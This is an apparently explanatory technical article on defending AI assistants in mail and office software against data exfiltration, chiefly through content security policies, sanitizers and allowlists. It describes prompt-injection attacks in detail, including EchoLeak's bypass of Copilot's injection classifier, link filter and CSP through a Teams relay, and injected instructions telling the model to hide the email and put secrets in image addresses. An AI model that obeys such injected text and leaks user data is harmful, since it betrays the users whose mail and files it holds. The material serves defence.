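# Content security policies and session hardening for AI assistants in productivity software

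## How an assistant's answer can send data out

A content security policy (CSP) is a list of rules that a website sends with a page and the browser enforces. The rules specify where the page may load images, scripts and other material from, and which addresses it may connect to. Session hardening is a looser term for measures that limit what an attacker can do with a user's signed-in access or with material a program carries over from earlier work. Both are part of ordinary web security and predate today's AI assistants.

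Content security policies and session hardening matter to AI because software companies have put language-model assistants inside email, documents and workplace chat. Such an assistant acts with the signed-in user's access to mail, files and chats, and a browser (or an app built like one) displays what it writes. Exfiltration is the sending of private data to a party who should not have it. An assistant can cause it just by including the wrong web address in an answer, without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server.

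### One request, from question to screen

When an employee asks the assistant in her mail program what a supplier promised about delivery dates, the software first searches for relevant messages and files, because the model has no copy of her mail. Microsoft calls basing an answer on such material "grounding". According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches through Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to an organisation's stored mail, files and calendars, and reaches only data that the user could already open. This restriction keeps her from seeing her colleagues' salary files, but it does not stop data she is allowed to read from leaking to a stranger.

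The software joins the user's question and the retrieved text into one prompt and sends it to the model, which returns an answer. Copilot runs security, compliance and privacy checks on that answer before the app shows it.

Assistants commonly write their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation for formatting. Asterisks around a word make it bold, and square brackets followed by an address in parentheses make a link. An exclamation mark in front of the brackets turns the link into an image. The client, meaning the part of the product that runs on the user's own machine, converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser fetches whatever images the HTML names. With a made-up and harmless address, the last steps look like this:

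```
The model writes:     ![Delivery chart](ADDRESS)
The client makes:     <img src="ADDRESS">

ADDRESS, in its parts:
    scheme   https
    host     images.example
    path     /chart.png
    query    note=delivery-on-friday

The browser sends to images.example:
    GET /chart.png?note=delivery-on-friday
```

The request carries both the path and the query to the server. "Delivery-on-friday" is therefore sent too, and whoever runs the server can read it in an ordinary access log. The server doesn't need to return a picture, since the text arrives before it answers.

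An image link in an assistant's answer can send data out without a click, because browsers load images automatically as they lay out a page. In *A New Era in LLM Security*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the front end of OpenAI's GPT-4 system automatically rendered image links from the model, whatever they contained. They also bypassed a check on addresses that OpenAI had added. Security researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim only has to use the assistant normally, while a one-click attack requires the victim to click a link. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a zero-click attack in which the attacker only had to send an email.

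### Why the model would write such an address

An instruction to put a user's mail inside an image address comes from someone other than the user, through prompt injection. In prompt injection, the model follows text in material the assistant reads, or in a link that opens the assistant, as if it were the user's instruction. The model receives the user's question and the retrieved mail as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which sentences are commands.

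Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that when an assistant can retrieve content, an attacker can give it instructions without having access to the chat. The attacker can leave them where the assistant will find them, such as in a web page, a code repository, an email, or a snippet that the user copies and pastes. They found that Bing Chat, running in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, followed instructions on the open page that a human visitor could not see. Email is a particular problem for productivity software because anyone who knows an employee's address can send text for her assistant to read.

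Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, credits the discovery of prompt injection to a team at the company Preamble, who reported it to OpenAI in May 2022. The developer Simon Willison named it later that year. Rehberger contrasts it with SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. Developers have precise instructions for preventing SQL injection but none for preventing prompt injection. Microsoft therefore tells organisations to "design systems with the expectation that some attacks will succeed."

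If some injections will get through, security also depends on limiting what an injected assistant can do. Willison argues that an injected assistant can steal data only if it has three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, and he thinks the way out is generally the easiest to remove. That seems right for office software, where an assistant that couldn't read the user's files or incoming mail would be of little use.

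A second reason to block data on its way out is that a fixed rule can do so however the attacker words the injection. A rule that refuses every image from an unlisted host, for example, gives the same result each time. A filter that tries to recognise malicious text will miss some, and an attacker can keep rewording until one version passes. Microsoft (2025) lists both sorts of defence for its own products, with "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among the measures that limit the damage. Such blocking covers only known methods, and if a rule has a gap, the same attack will get through every time.

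### What browsers already forbid, and what they allow

Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) treats two addresses as having the same origin only if all three parts match. The http and https versions of a site therefore have different origins, as do two hosts under the same domain name.

The same-origin policy is the set of browser rules built on this division. Its main effect is that a script on one origin generally cannot read what another origin returns. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that the policy is needed because a browser may attach a user's cookies, the small tokens that sites use to recognise her, to requests triggered by another site. Without the policy, a malicious page could request her Gmail inbox with her cookies attached and read the response.

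Barth states that the same-origin policy lets one origin send information to another and display images from anywhere. His practical reason is that a browser that blocked all requests between origins would stop people from following links to other sites. So when a chat page requests an image from an attacker's server, the browser is working as designed. The page can read little of the response, but the attacker doesn't need it to.

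CSP was originally designed to stop cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into another site's page, for instance by posting it in a forum message. The browser cannot distinguish the script from the forum's own code and runs it with the forum's full authority. Stamm, Sterne and Markham (2010), in *Reining in the Web with Content Security Policy*, proposed that sites declare in advance what their pages should contain. Their design, developed at Mozilla, blocked inline scripts (those written directly into the page) and let the site name permitted sources for each type of content. Each such rule is called a directive (img-src, for example, governs images), and the addresses it permits form its allowlist. They implemented the design in Firefox with about 4,000 lines of code and spent roughly four hours adapting a copy of Mozilla's add-ons site to it. When they inserted an inline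 script and an image from another domain into a page, the browser blocked both.

The image test shows that Stamm and colleagues considered data leaks from the start. They described "data leak attacks", in which the request itself carries the data, and said of the attacker that "it may be success enough for them to simply see HTTP requests." Their policy did not govern links that a user clicks, a limit that still matters. They considered persuading someone to click a form of deception, which they put out of scope.

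Zalewski doubted that a policy could stop leaks at all. In notes from 2011 on what attackers could do without scripts, he judged any such attempt "very unlikely to be successful." He argued that browsers had too many side channels, and that an attacker could also move private data into public view within a single site, for example by making the victim's home address the text of a product review. He assumed that the attacker could write arbitrary HTML into the page. Attackers have far less to work with in a client that accepts only a little Markdown, so his pessimism only partly applies there. His point that data can leak through destinations the policy permits still applies, and such leaks have caused real trouble since.

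CSP still focuses mainly on scripts. W3C's current draft, *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), describes CSP as a way to limit the harm from injected content, such as cross-site scripting, and as a backstop "not intended as a first line of defense." A newer proposal, Connection Allowlists, is meant to prevent exfiltration through any channel, but according to CentralCSP's *Connection-Allowlist*, it was available only in a Chrome trial in 2026.

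### When the untrusted author is the site's own model

Cross-site scripting requires a bug where a programmer forgot to neutralise a visitor's text before displaying it. An attacker doesn't need such a bug in an assistant, because the assistant is built to display what the model writes. Anyone who can steer the model can therefore put content on the page through its answer.

An assistant's answer can send data out without any script, because loading a resource that the policy permits is enough. This changes how one should read an existing policy. In 2010, Stamm and colleagues offered a sample policy for an auction site that allowed scripts only from a single trusted server but images from anywhere. That was sensible for auctions, but on a page that shows an assistant's answers, it would block an injected script and still let an injected image send out the user's mail.

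An attacker can also steal more through an embedded assistant than through an older image-injection attack, which could send out at most what was already on the page. The assistant can search the mailbox, pick out what matters and condense it to fit in a web address. Greshake and colleagues observed that attackers may not need to script these steps, since stating a goal can be enough.

Page designers also have to deal with the older danger of an assistant's output running as a script. Rehberger cites a case in which this happened in DeepSeek's web application and led to full account takeover.

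Account takeover and data leakage also involve different kinds of session. A sign-in session is the period in which a service treats requests as coming from an authenticated user, usually because they include a cookie or token. A conversation session is the prompts, retrieved material, memory and permissions that the assistant keeps from one turn to the next. In the image attack, the attacker never obtains the sign-in cookie and doesn't need it, because the assistant has already used the user's access to collect the data.

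Injected text can stay in a conversation session for a long time. Rehberger showed in 2024 that a web page, document or image could add instructions to ChatGPT's long-term memory that made the assistant send out the user's later conversations without the user's knowledge. Signing out and back in would not have removed those instructions. Wu and colleagues found a different kind of leak, in which a file uploaded in one ChatGPT session could be opened from another.

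### The reports of 2023 and 2024

The image route became public in the spring of 2023. Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported it to Microsoft on 8 April. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes a demonstration in which text on a web page took control of the assistant at once but delayed the image for a couple of turns. The image request then sent a secret from elsewhere on the same page to Rehberger's server. A comment or an advertisement could have carried the injection.

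Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the problem, though a later Embrace The Red post, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, dates the fix to May. CSP was designed mainly to restrict scripts, but as far as he could tell from outside, at least part of the fix was a new CSP that let the chatbot's images load from only four of Bing's own hosts.

ChatGPT had the same flaw. Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an attack in which a website added instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, and the visitor then pasted the text into ChatGPT without checking it. Willison (2023) noted that April that the attack used a single-pixel image to collect the data. OpenAI at first declined to fix the problem. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, it began checking image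 addresses in December 2023, and then only in the web app.

Anthropic fixed the vulnerability in Claude two weeks after Rehberger reported it on 12 July 2023. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* reports that the user then had to click "Show Image" before the client fetched anything. Microsoft took a different approach in its Azure AI Playground that September. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* reports that Microsoft apparently inserted a space into the image notation so that the client no longer recognised it.

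Within a year, vendors had tried a browser policy, a confirmation click, altered text and an address check, each at a different point between the model and the network. They differ in what an outsider can verify. Anyone can read a site's CSP in the browser, but OpenAI checked addresses on a server, so Rehberger could only guess why one of his test addresses passed and a nearly identical one did not.

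*Trust No AI*, from December 2024, expands his list to eleven affected products, including Google's Bard, NotebookLM and Colab, GitHub Copilot Chat and Discord. He included only products where he had found and reported the flaw himself, so eleven is a minimum and gives little indication of how common the flaw was overall. He does rank it among the most common flaws in applications of this type.

Assistants can still leak data through the images they fetch. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* reports that HuggingChat fetched images from URLs built with private data. The security firm told Hugging Face in December 2025 and published the finding after getting no reply. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported research by Permiso Security showing that ChatGPT still fetched images and displayed live links from a page it had just summarised. A content security policy (CSP) does not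 always prevent such leaks. Willison recounts that the email product Superhuman had a CSP when researchers broke it in January 2026. Its allowlist included a Google host whose forms store whatever data a request carries. An attacker can use a service like this, at an allowed address, as a relay.

### The routes out, and what answers each

Images are the best-documented way for an answer to send data out, but there are others. Two more controls apply here. A sanitizer is code that removes or neutralises dangerous markup and addresses before the client displays an answer. A sandboxed frame is an embedded page that the browser blocks from doing certain things, such as accessing the host page's data.

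| Route | What makes the request | What the user does | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic loads | The browser, when it displays an image or applies a style sheet | Nothing | A CSP with a short allowlist, backed by a sanitizer |
| Clicked links | The browser, when it follows the link | Clicks once | A sanitizer that removes or exposes unfamiliar addresses |
| Interactive content | Code inside a chart, form or small program that the assistant wrote | Opens or uses it | A sandboxed frame with a strict CSP of its own |
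| Server-side requests | A link previewer, an image-fetching service or the assistant's web tool | Often nothing | Limits on where the server may connect, and approval for risky actions |

A link in an assistant's answer can carry hidden data. In February 2024, Rehberger reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and put what it found into a link, encoded in invisible characters, so the user saw an ordinary link. Microsoft fixed this in July. Amazon addressed a similar problem in Amazon Q for Business by no longer rendering links at all, which is effective but also deprives users of every legitimate citation.

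Server-side requests are not subject to the browser's rules, because the browser does not make them. Slack, Discord and Teams automatically contact a linked page to build a preview, so posting a link can send out the data inside it. Tools that act for the user can send data out more directly. One of Rehberger's demonstrations used a ChatGPT plugin for the automation service Zapier to steal a user's email, and the fix was to ask for confirmation before sending.

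A leak can also involve more than one product. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email the user's own inbox without asking her. The message stayed within her account, but it could contain external images, and data leaked when she opened it. Even the strictest content security policy on the assistant's own page would not have applied where she read her mail.

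## Writing the policy for the page that shows the answer

A server sends a CSP in a header that accompanies a web page. Suppose a mail program at `mail.example` shows its assistant in a side panel. The panel is a separate page from `chat.example`, which the mail program displays in a frame. It fetches answers from `api.chat.example`, takes its icons from `static.chat.example`, and runs interactive charts in a further frame from `widgets.example`. A complete policy for the panel could look like this, with line breaks added for legibility:

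```
Reporting-Endpoints: csp="/csp-reports"
Content-Security-Policy:
    default-src 'none';
    img-src static.chat.example/icons/;
    media-src 'none';
    font-src 'self';
    style-src 'self';
    connect-src api.chat.example;
    frame-src widgets.example;
    form-action 'none';
    base-uri 'none';
    object-src 'none';
    script-src 'nonce-RANDOM';
    frame-ancestors mail.example;
    require-trusted-types-for 'script';
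    webrtc 'block';
    report-to csp
```

Semicolons separate directives. `'self'` means the page's own origin, here `chat.example`, and `'none'` permits nothing. A host without a path covers every address on that host. A wildcard such as `*.chat.example` covers all subdomains but not `chat.example` itself.

Some mistakes in a policy are easy to miss. Under W3C's draft standard, the browser ignores the second of two directives with the same name, and `'none'` has no effect when the directive also lists another source. If the server sends two policies, a request has to satisfy both, so a developer can't loosen a strict company-wide policy by adding a second header. A page can also set its policy in a `<meta>` tag, but the browser then ignores `frame-ancestors` and doesn't apply the policy to anything earlier in the page.

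### Start by refusing everything

`default-src` covers every kind of load that has no directive of its own. W3C suggests setting it to `'none'` and then permitting only what the page needs. At first, the panel shows no icons and receives no answers until a developer lists their sources. But the browser also blocks loads that nobody thought to forbid, such as prefetching, where a page asks the browser to fetch something it may need later. Prefetching has no directive of its own, so a policy that bans images, scripts and fonts but lacks `default-src` still lets data out through prefetching.

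A specific directive such as `img-src` overrides `default-src` for the type of resource it covers. A policy of `default-src 'none'; img-src *` therefore lets an answer load images from anywhere, and each request can carry data out, so one loose directive can allow exfiltration even when the others are strict. `base-uri`, `form-action` and `frame-ancestors` never fall back to `default-src`. If the developer leaves them out, the policy doesn't restrict the page's base URL, where its forms can submit data, or which sites can embed it.

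### Images, media, fonts and styles

`img-src` blocks the zero-click image attack, but some products still ship without it. In December 2025, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet described such a case in *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend*. The product was Dify, an open-source platform for building language model applications. The researcher gave a Dify chatbot two PDF files to search, one of which contained hidden text. When the user asked about a certain subject, the chatbot retrieved that text, and the model wrote an image address containing the user's name from the chat. The browser then sent the name to an outside server.

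Dify's chat page applied no CSP to images by default, so the browser would fetch them from any domain. The demonstration leaked only a name, but the same request could have carried anything in the conversation. A single `img-src` line listing only Dify's own host would have blocked the request. After finding the same flaw in HuggingChat, PromptArmor recommended a strong CSP and a prompt that shows the user the full address before the client loads an outside image.

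If `img-src` is too strict, senders' photographs, document thumbnails and pictures from the web disappear from answers. Developers then tend to add hosts until the complaints stop, and each new host is another place an answer can send data. Charts that the panel draws itself are easier to accommodate because the panel can put the whole picture into a `data:` address, which the browser displays without contacting a server. W3C warns against permitting `data:` for scripts, because an attacker could then write a script into the address.

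`media-src` does the same job for audio, video and subtitle files. Setting it to `'none'` stops an assistant from reading answers aloud if the speech comes from an audio file. `font-src` stops a style rule in the answer from requesting a font from an address the attacker chose. If it is too strict, the panel falls back to a standard typeface, and icons that come from a font appear as empty boxes.

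`style-src` matters for security because an attacker can use style rules to read parts of a page. W3C's draft describes a rule that tests how an attribute in the page's markup begins and requests a particular address if the test succeeds. With enough such rules, an attacker can work out a secret piece by piece. `style-src 'self'` blocks any styles included in an answer, and `img-src` and `font-src` limit where a style that gets through could send requests. However, `style-src 'self'` also blocks the inline styles that some libraries use to lay out formulas or colour program code. A developer can permit known style blocks with a nonce, described below, but a nonce doesn't cover style attributes on individual elements. Permitting all inline styles with `'unsafe-inline'` restores the formulas' layout but also permits inline styles in the answer.

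### Scripts and connections

The panel needs scripts, so `script-src` has to allow the application's scripts and block any that an answer contains. The server can do this with a nonce, a random value that it generates for each response and puts in both the header and its own script tags. The browser runs only scripts whose tags carry that value. An injected answer can't include it because neither the model nor the attacker has access to it. The browser also blocks script written into an attribute, such as code set to run when an image fails to load, because nonces apply only to whole script and style elements.

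W3C requires a new nonce each time the server sends the policy and recommends at least 128 random bits. Nonces therefore don't work for a page stored as a fixed file and served to everyone from a cache. For such a page, the developer can instead list a hash, a fingerprint of the script's exact text, for each permitted script. Some libraries build code from text while running, and they break unless the policy includes the keyword `'unsafe-eval'`.

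Other libraries load further scripts, which the keyword `'strict-dynamic'` allows as long as a script with the nonce adds them. This is convenient, but if an answer can influence which script the trusted code loads, the browser will run whatever script an attacker chooses. W3C advises avoiding the keyword where possible.

Even with nonces, a programmer can insert an uncleaned answer into the page by mistake. The line `require-trusted-types-for 'script'` addresses this by turning on Trusted Types. As Web Almanac's *Security* explains, they make the browser refuse plain text at the points where a script turns text into live page content. The text must first go through a function the developer has designated, which in a chat panel can be the sanitizer. A programmer who forgets to clean an answer then gets an error during development. Older libraries that write HTML directly cause the same error,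 so developers have to adapt or replace them.

`connect-src` governs the connections that scripts open, including those that deliver the answer. If it omits the company's own API, no answer arrives. It mainly limits the damage from a script that gets past the other rules. It also covers the `ping` attribute, which an answer could add to a link without using a script, and which makes the browser notify a second address when the user clicks.

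`object-src` covers content loaded through `<object>` and `<embed>` tags, which can start a request without a click. Setting it to `'none'` breaks PDF viewers built on those tags. `base-uri` controls the `<base>` tag, which changes how every relative URL on the page resolves. If an answer could insert that tag, the panel's own script tag, which carries a valid nonce, might load a script from an attacker's server. An application that sets its own `<base>` tag needs `base-uri` set to `'self'` instead of `'none'`.

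### Frames and forms

If an answer could insert a frame, the browser would immediately request the framed page and send any data in its URL. The `frame-src` directive limits frames to the listed hosts. Document previews, embedded videos and the sandboxed frame where the panel runs interactive content will not load if their hosts are missing from the list.

`form-action` limits where a form can send what the user types. Without it, an answer could include a fake form that asks the user to sign in again and sends the password to an attacker. The directive can also block genuine sign-in if the panel submits a form to a separate identity service that the policy doesn't list.

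`frame-ancestors` restricts which sites may display the panel in a frame and doesn't affect generated content. It prevents an outside site from loading the panel invisibly and tricking the user into clicking its buttons. The policy for an embedded assistant has to list every product that hosts it, or the panel won't appear in the ones left out.

### Five loads against the policy

The table applies the policy to five requests that could start from the panel. The note in the addresses stands for private data.

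| Request | Rule that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image at `images.example/chart.png?note=delivery-on-friday` | `img-src`, which doesn't list the host | Blocked |
| Image at `static.chat.example/icons/pdf.svg?note=delivery-on-friday` | `img-src`, which lists the host and the folder | Loaded |
| Script at `chat.example/old.js`, in a tag without the nonce | `script-src`, which accepts only the nonce | Blocked |
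| Prefetch of `images.example/next?note=delivery-on-friday` | `default-src`, because no directive lists the host | Blocked |
| Page at `supplier.example/terms?note=delivery-on-friday`, after a click on a link | None | Opened |

The second request goes through with the note attached because the browser checks the scheme, host, port and path against the policy but ignores the query. This is harmless if the host only serves icons and its operator protects the access logs, but dangerous if the host is a relay. CSP cannot allow an image while blocking extra data in its query.

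The browser can report each blocked request to the address specified with `report-to`, and the report includes the blocked address with its query. For the first request, "delivery-on-friday" therefore ends up in the reporting log. If a company uses an outside service to collect these reports, that service receives whatever the attacker tried to steal. The panel above reports to its own server for this reason, and the log there needs the same protection as the mail itself. W3C also warns that an attacker can control what reports contain, so a dashboard must neutralise the text before displaying it.

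### The policy recommended after EchoLeak

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral analyse an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that got past its CSP through a relay on a permitted Microsoft address. They recommend a policy that blocks everything by default, permits only first-party origins, and avoids wildcards. It allows connections only to the page's own origin and a company interface, and sets `script-src`, `object-src`, `base-uri`, `form-action` and `frame-src` to `'none'`.

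Setting `script-src 'none'` on the chat panel would disable the application, because a typical panel needs scripts to send the question, receive the answer and convert its Markdown into HTML. The rule suits only a separate frame that displays the finished answer while the panel's scripts run outside it. The panel can create this frame by writing HTML directly into it. The browser then gives the frame a copy of the panel's policy, and a `<meta>` tag at the top of the HTML can add `script-src 'none'`. Buttons for copying or rating the answer have to sit outside the frame or be controlled by scripts outside it.

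Some of Reddy and Gujral's other recommendations don't suit that frame. They call for Trusted Types, which restrict a page's scripts and so do nothing on a page that runs none. They also suggest `frame-ancestors 'none'`, which forbids every site from framing the page. Setting it on the answer page would stop the panel from displaying that page, and setting it on the panel would stop the mail program from displaying the panel. A developer using their list has to divide it between the two pages, with nonces, Trusted Types and `connect-src` on the panel and the ban on scripts on the answer frame.

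Reddy and Gujral also present a table assessing eight defences against six steps of the attack. They credit a strict CSP with stopping the automatic image request, the relay and the zero-click leak as a whole. These assessments are based on reasoning rather than measurement, and they label the table theoretical in its caption. Although they refer to "full coverage in our tests" in the text, they state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments and did not reproduce the attack.

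At least two of the table's marks are doubtful. Copilot already had a CSP that restricted images, so a stricter one stops the relay only if its allowlist excludes the relay's host. The table also shows an allowlist of addresses failing against the automatic image but stopping the zero-click leak, which depended on that image. The table is useful as a checklist of what to test, but a buyer shouldn't accept it as evidence that any of these defences works.

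### What sites have deployed

Most policies on the web have been much looser than the one printed above. For *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) searched a Google corpus of roughly 100 billion pages and found a CSP on 1,680,867 hosts, with 26,011 distinct policies. An attacker could bypass 94.72% of those policies, and 99.34% of the hosts had a policy that gave no protection against cross-site scripting.

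When a content security policy failed, it was usually because it permitted inline scripts or scripts from any host. Policies that listed trusted hosts also often failed, because 14 of the 15 hosts most commonly listed for scripts served something an attacker could misuse. Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google concluded that nobody could maintain a safe list for a complex application, and they recommended nonces instead.

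Their figures are now a decade old and concern scripts. They also argued that the other directives improve security only if the policy stops scripts, because an attacker's script can get around them. That argument is weaker for a client that accepts only simple Markdown, because `img-src` can stop a leak there even if the policy fails their test.

CSP has since become more common. Web Almanac found a policy on 21.9% of pages in its 2025 survey, up from 18.5% a year earlier. The two most common policies only enforced encrypted connections or controlled which sites could frame the page, so neither would have stopped an assistant's answer from loading an image from an outside host. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* covers 819,002 popular sites that responded on 13 June 2026, of which 170,057 had a policy. Of those policies, 24.7% used nonces and 0.2% required Trusted Types. Report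 URI sells CSP monitoring, so it has an interest in showing that policies need attention, but it publishes its raw data.

Report URI found `'unsafe-inline'`, the keyword that permits inline code, in 46.8% of policies, and Web Almanac found it in 92%. The figures probably differ because Web Almanac counted only policies with a `script-src` directive, while Report URI counted all policies. Both somewhat overstate how many policies allow inline scripts, since browsers ignore the keyword for scripts when a nonce is present. Neither survey reports on AI assistants separately, so neither shows how many lack an image policy as Dify did.

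### Where the standard stops

In 2018 Google's Artur Janc, one of the researchers behind the 2016 study, wrote that preventing exfiltration "isn't really a goal of CSP3." The current draft has a section on exfiltration, which recommends using a policy as an allowlist of the servers a page may contact. The rules still don't cover several exfiltration routes.

The largest remaining gap is that CSP doesn't restrict where ordinary links can take a user. Among navigations that leave a page, it checks only form submissions and `javascript:` addresses, which run code instead of opening a page. An earlier draft included a directive, `navigate-to`, that would have restricted links too. It never shipped in Chrome or Firefox, and Mozilla's *Remove (disabled by default) CSP directive `navigate-to`* cites concerns that it leaked information about redirects and other sites. For example, a malicious page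 could have used it to find out whether a visitor was logged in to another site. The standard's editors suggested removing it, and W3C's current draft no longer contains it. Developers therefore have to deal with dangerous links before the panel displays them.

Name lookups are another gap. Before contacting a host, the browser looks up its numerical address in the domain name system, and the request can reach a server that the domain's owner runs. An attacker can therefore put data into the host name and collect it from the lookup alone. In *Connection Allowlists*, West, who works at Google and helps edit the CSP standard, gives lookups that a page requests in advance as an example of what CSP fails to cover. An answer would need a `<link>` tag to request such a lookup, and a sanitizer can remove the tag.

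West's other example is WebRTC, the browser feature that connects users directly, as in video calls. W3C's draft now includes a `webrtc` directive that can block these connections. `default-src` doesn't cover them, so the worked policy has a separate line for them. A page needs a script to open a WebRTC connection, so this is mainly a concern for interactive content that the assistant writes.

A path in a policy also restricts less than it appears to. The panel permits images only from the `icons` folder on `static.chat.example`. But if an address in that folder redirects the browser, the browser checks only the scheme, host and port of the new address. The redirect could lead to any folder on the same host, including one where strangers can upload files. W3C accepted this weakness because a malicious site could otherwise test one path after another to learn where another site had redirected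 the user. A developer should therefore treat the whole host as permitted.

Finally, a CSP applies only to web documents and the background scripts called workers and worklets. A phone or desktop app that draws the answer with its own code therefore enforces no CSP. If that app fetches images automatically, it remains exposed to the same attack after the company has fixed the website, so its developers have to check addresses in the app or on the server. An app that shows the answer in a built-in browser view can enforce a policy if the page inside carries one. Browser extensions are also partly exempt, because W3C advises browsers not to let a site's policy interfere with them. An assistant that comes as an extension shouldn't rely on the policy of the page it appears on.

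West designed Connection Allowlists to close several of these gaps. The site sends a separate header with a single list of permitted addresses for all connection types. West argues that CSP's division by type is wrong for this purpose, since a leak through a font request does as much harm as one through an image. According to Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026), the list covers navigation, redirects, WebRTC and early name lookups, and one intended use is containing code written by generative AI.

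The feature has moved beyond its trial, and Chrome for Developers (2026) lists it among the main additions in Chrome 152, released in August. However, a strict list can prevent users from signing in through an outside identity provider unless the site lists that provider's addresses (Chrome for Developers, *FedCM*, 2026). If the browser treats a clicked citation like any other navigation, a panel that cites outside pages would also have to list those pages, or its links would be blocked.

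West's draft leaves some routes open. A script can still pass data to another page through the browser's internal messaging, or look for a page on the same origin with a looser list. The draft also blocks every redirect for now, which West expects to be too strict for real sites. Support outside Chrome is uncertain because, as West (2026) noted in February, neither Apple nor Mozilla had formally responded to requests for a position. A company with some employees on Safari or Firefox can add the header for its Chrome users, but it still needs a full CSP for everyone.

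## Deciding which addresses to allow

Data can leak through the hosts on the allowlist even when every directive is correct. Once the browser has sent a request to a permitted host, the policy has no further effect, and the host may pass the data on or store it where an outsider can read it. The best-known attacks that got past an assistant's CSP all used a permitted host.

A relay, meaning a permitted host that fetches outside addresses from its own server, is more dangerous than a permitted host that only redirects. The browser checks every step of a redirect against the policy, so it blocks an image request that is redirected to an unlisted server. This rule goes back to Mozilla's *Security/CSP/Spec*, an early text of the standard. With a relay, the browser never handles the request to the outside address, so it can't block it.

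### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot already restricted images with a CSP when researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found a way around it. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that they spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the lab's own account of the attack, which started with an email that anyone could send to an employee. Microsoft checked incoming material with a classifier trained to spot prompt injections. The researchers got past it by writing their instructions as if they were meant for the employee, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia thinks such classifiers are hard to train because injections can take so many forms and good collections of real ones are scarce.

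Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the employee asked a question. The researchers therefore wrote a long message that repeated the instructions under headings on common office subjects, such as staff induction and leave. They didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests it retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics. The employee didn't have to open the message.

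The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it had into a web address. This information could include the earlier conversation and any file or message that Copilot had retrieved. They also told the model not to mention the email, so the answer gave the employee no hint of where the instructions had come from.

Copilot's next defence was a filter that removed outside links from answers. It caught links in the usual Markdown notation but missed reference-style links, which put the address on a separate line. This gave the researchers an attack that needed one click from the user. The filter had the same gap for images, which load without a click.

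At this point the CSP blocked the image because the researchers' server wasn't on Copilot's list of image sources. But that list, which Ravia prints in full, was long, with 29 distinct entries, 11 of them with wildcards. Another 14 lines are repeats, which suggests that someone joined two lists without checking the result. Judging by their names, some entries were for test systems, and others for storage in Microsoft's Chinese and US government clouds, which an ordinary customer's browser has no reason to contact.

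The researchers then searched the permitted hosts for a relay. They started with SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, because the list permitted `*.sharepoint.com` and every customer's sites have a subdomain there. Microsoft had already closed several of the routes they tried. Eventually they found a service for embedding outside content that made Microsoft's server fetch an address. This route worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

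A Teams service did the same without an invitation, and the employee only had to ask Copilot a question. The list permitted `*.teams.microsoft.com`, so the browser sent the image request to the service, which then fetched the outside address containing the private data.

Willison described the Teams service as an open redirect, an address that forwards the browser to any URL the caller specifies. Ravia described the server as making the request itself, which fits the result better because the browser would have blocked a redirect to an unlisted host. If so, the victim's network carried only a request to Teams, which a company firewall would normally allow.

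Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Goldman, Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. It deployed the full fix on its servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's advisory and Aim's findings both came out on June 11. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" and that the delay was partly because the problem was new. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

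In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe two changes Microsoft made. Copilot began stripping embedded images and reference-style Markdown links from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to prevent Copilot from accessing outside messages in some contexts. Stripping links from an email wouldn't by itself stop the model from writing a new one in its answer. Whether that link could send data out through Teams would still depend on which addresses the allowlist permits and which ones the Teams service will fetch.

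Rehberger's 2023 Bing Chat demonstration needed no click, and Willison notes that a dozen products had similar leaks before EchoLeak. These precedents weaken Aim's claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack on an AI agent. Ravia makes the narrower, more convincing claim that in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the chatbot at the malicious material or the attacker could obtain only limited data. In EchoLeak, the attacker delivered the material by email and could ask for anything in the model's context.

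Ravia also says that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft could have prevented it with a shorter list. Copilot presumably needed pictures from only a few Teams hosts, but the wildcard also allowed every other service under that domain. If the list had named exact hosts, the browser would have blocked the last step unless Copilot needed the host of the fetching service. Researchers later used Bing, which was on the same list, in the SearchLeak and ReLeak attacks.

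### A permitted host that stores what it receives

A relay can store data for the attacker to read later instead of sending it on, as Google Forms did in the attack on the email product Superhuman. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains that Superhuman's CSP permitted `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms. A form's creator can make a link with the answers already filled in, and opening one version of that link submits the form. In this attack, the browser's request for an image added a record, although by convention such requests only retrieve data.

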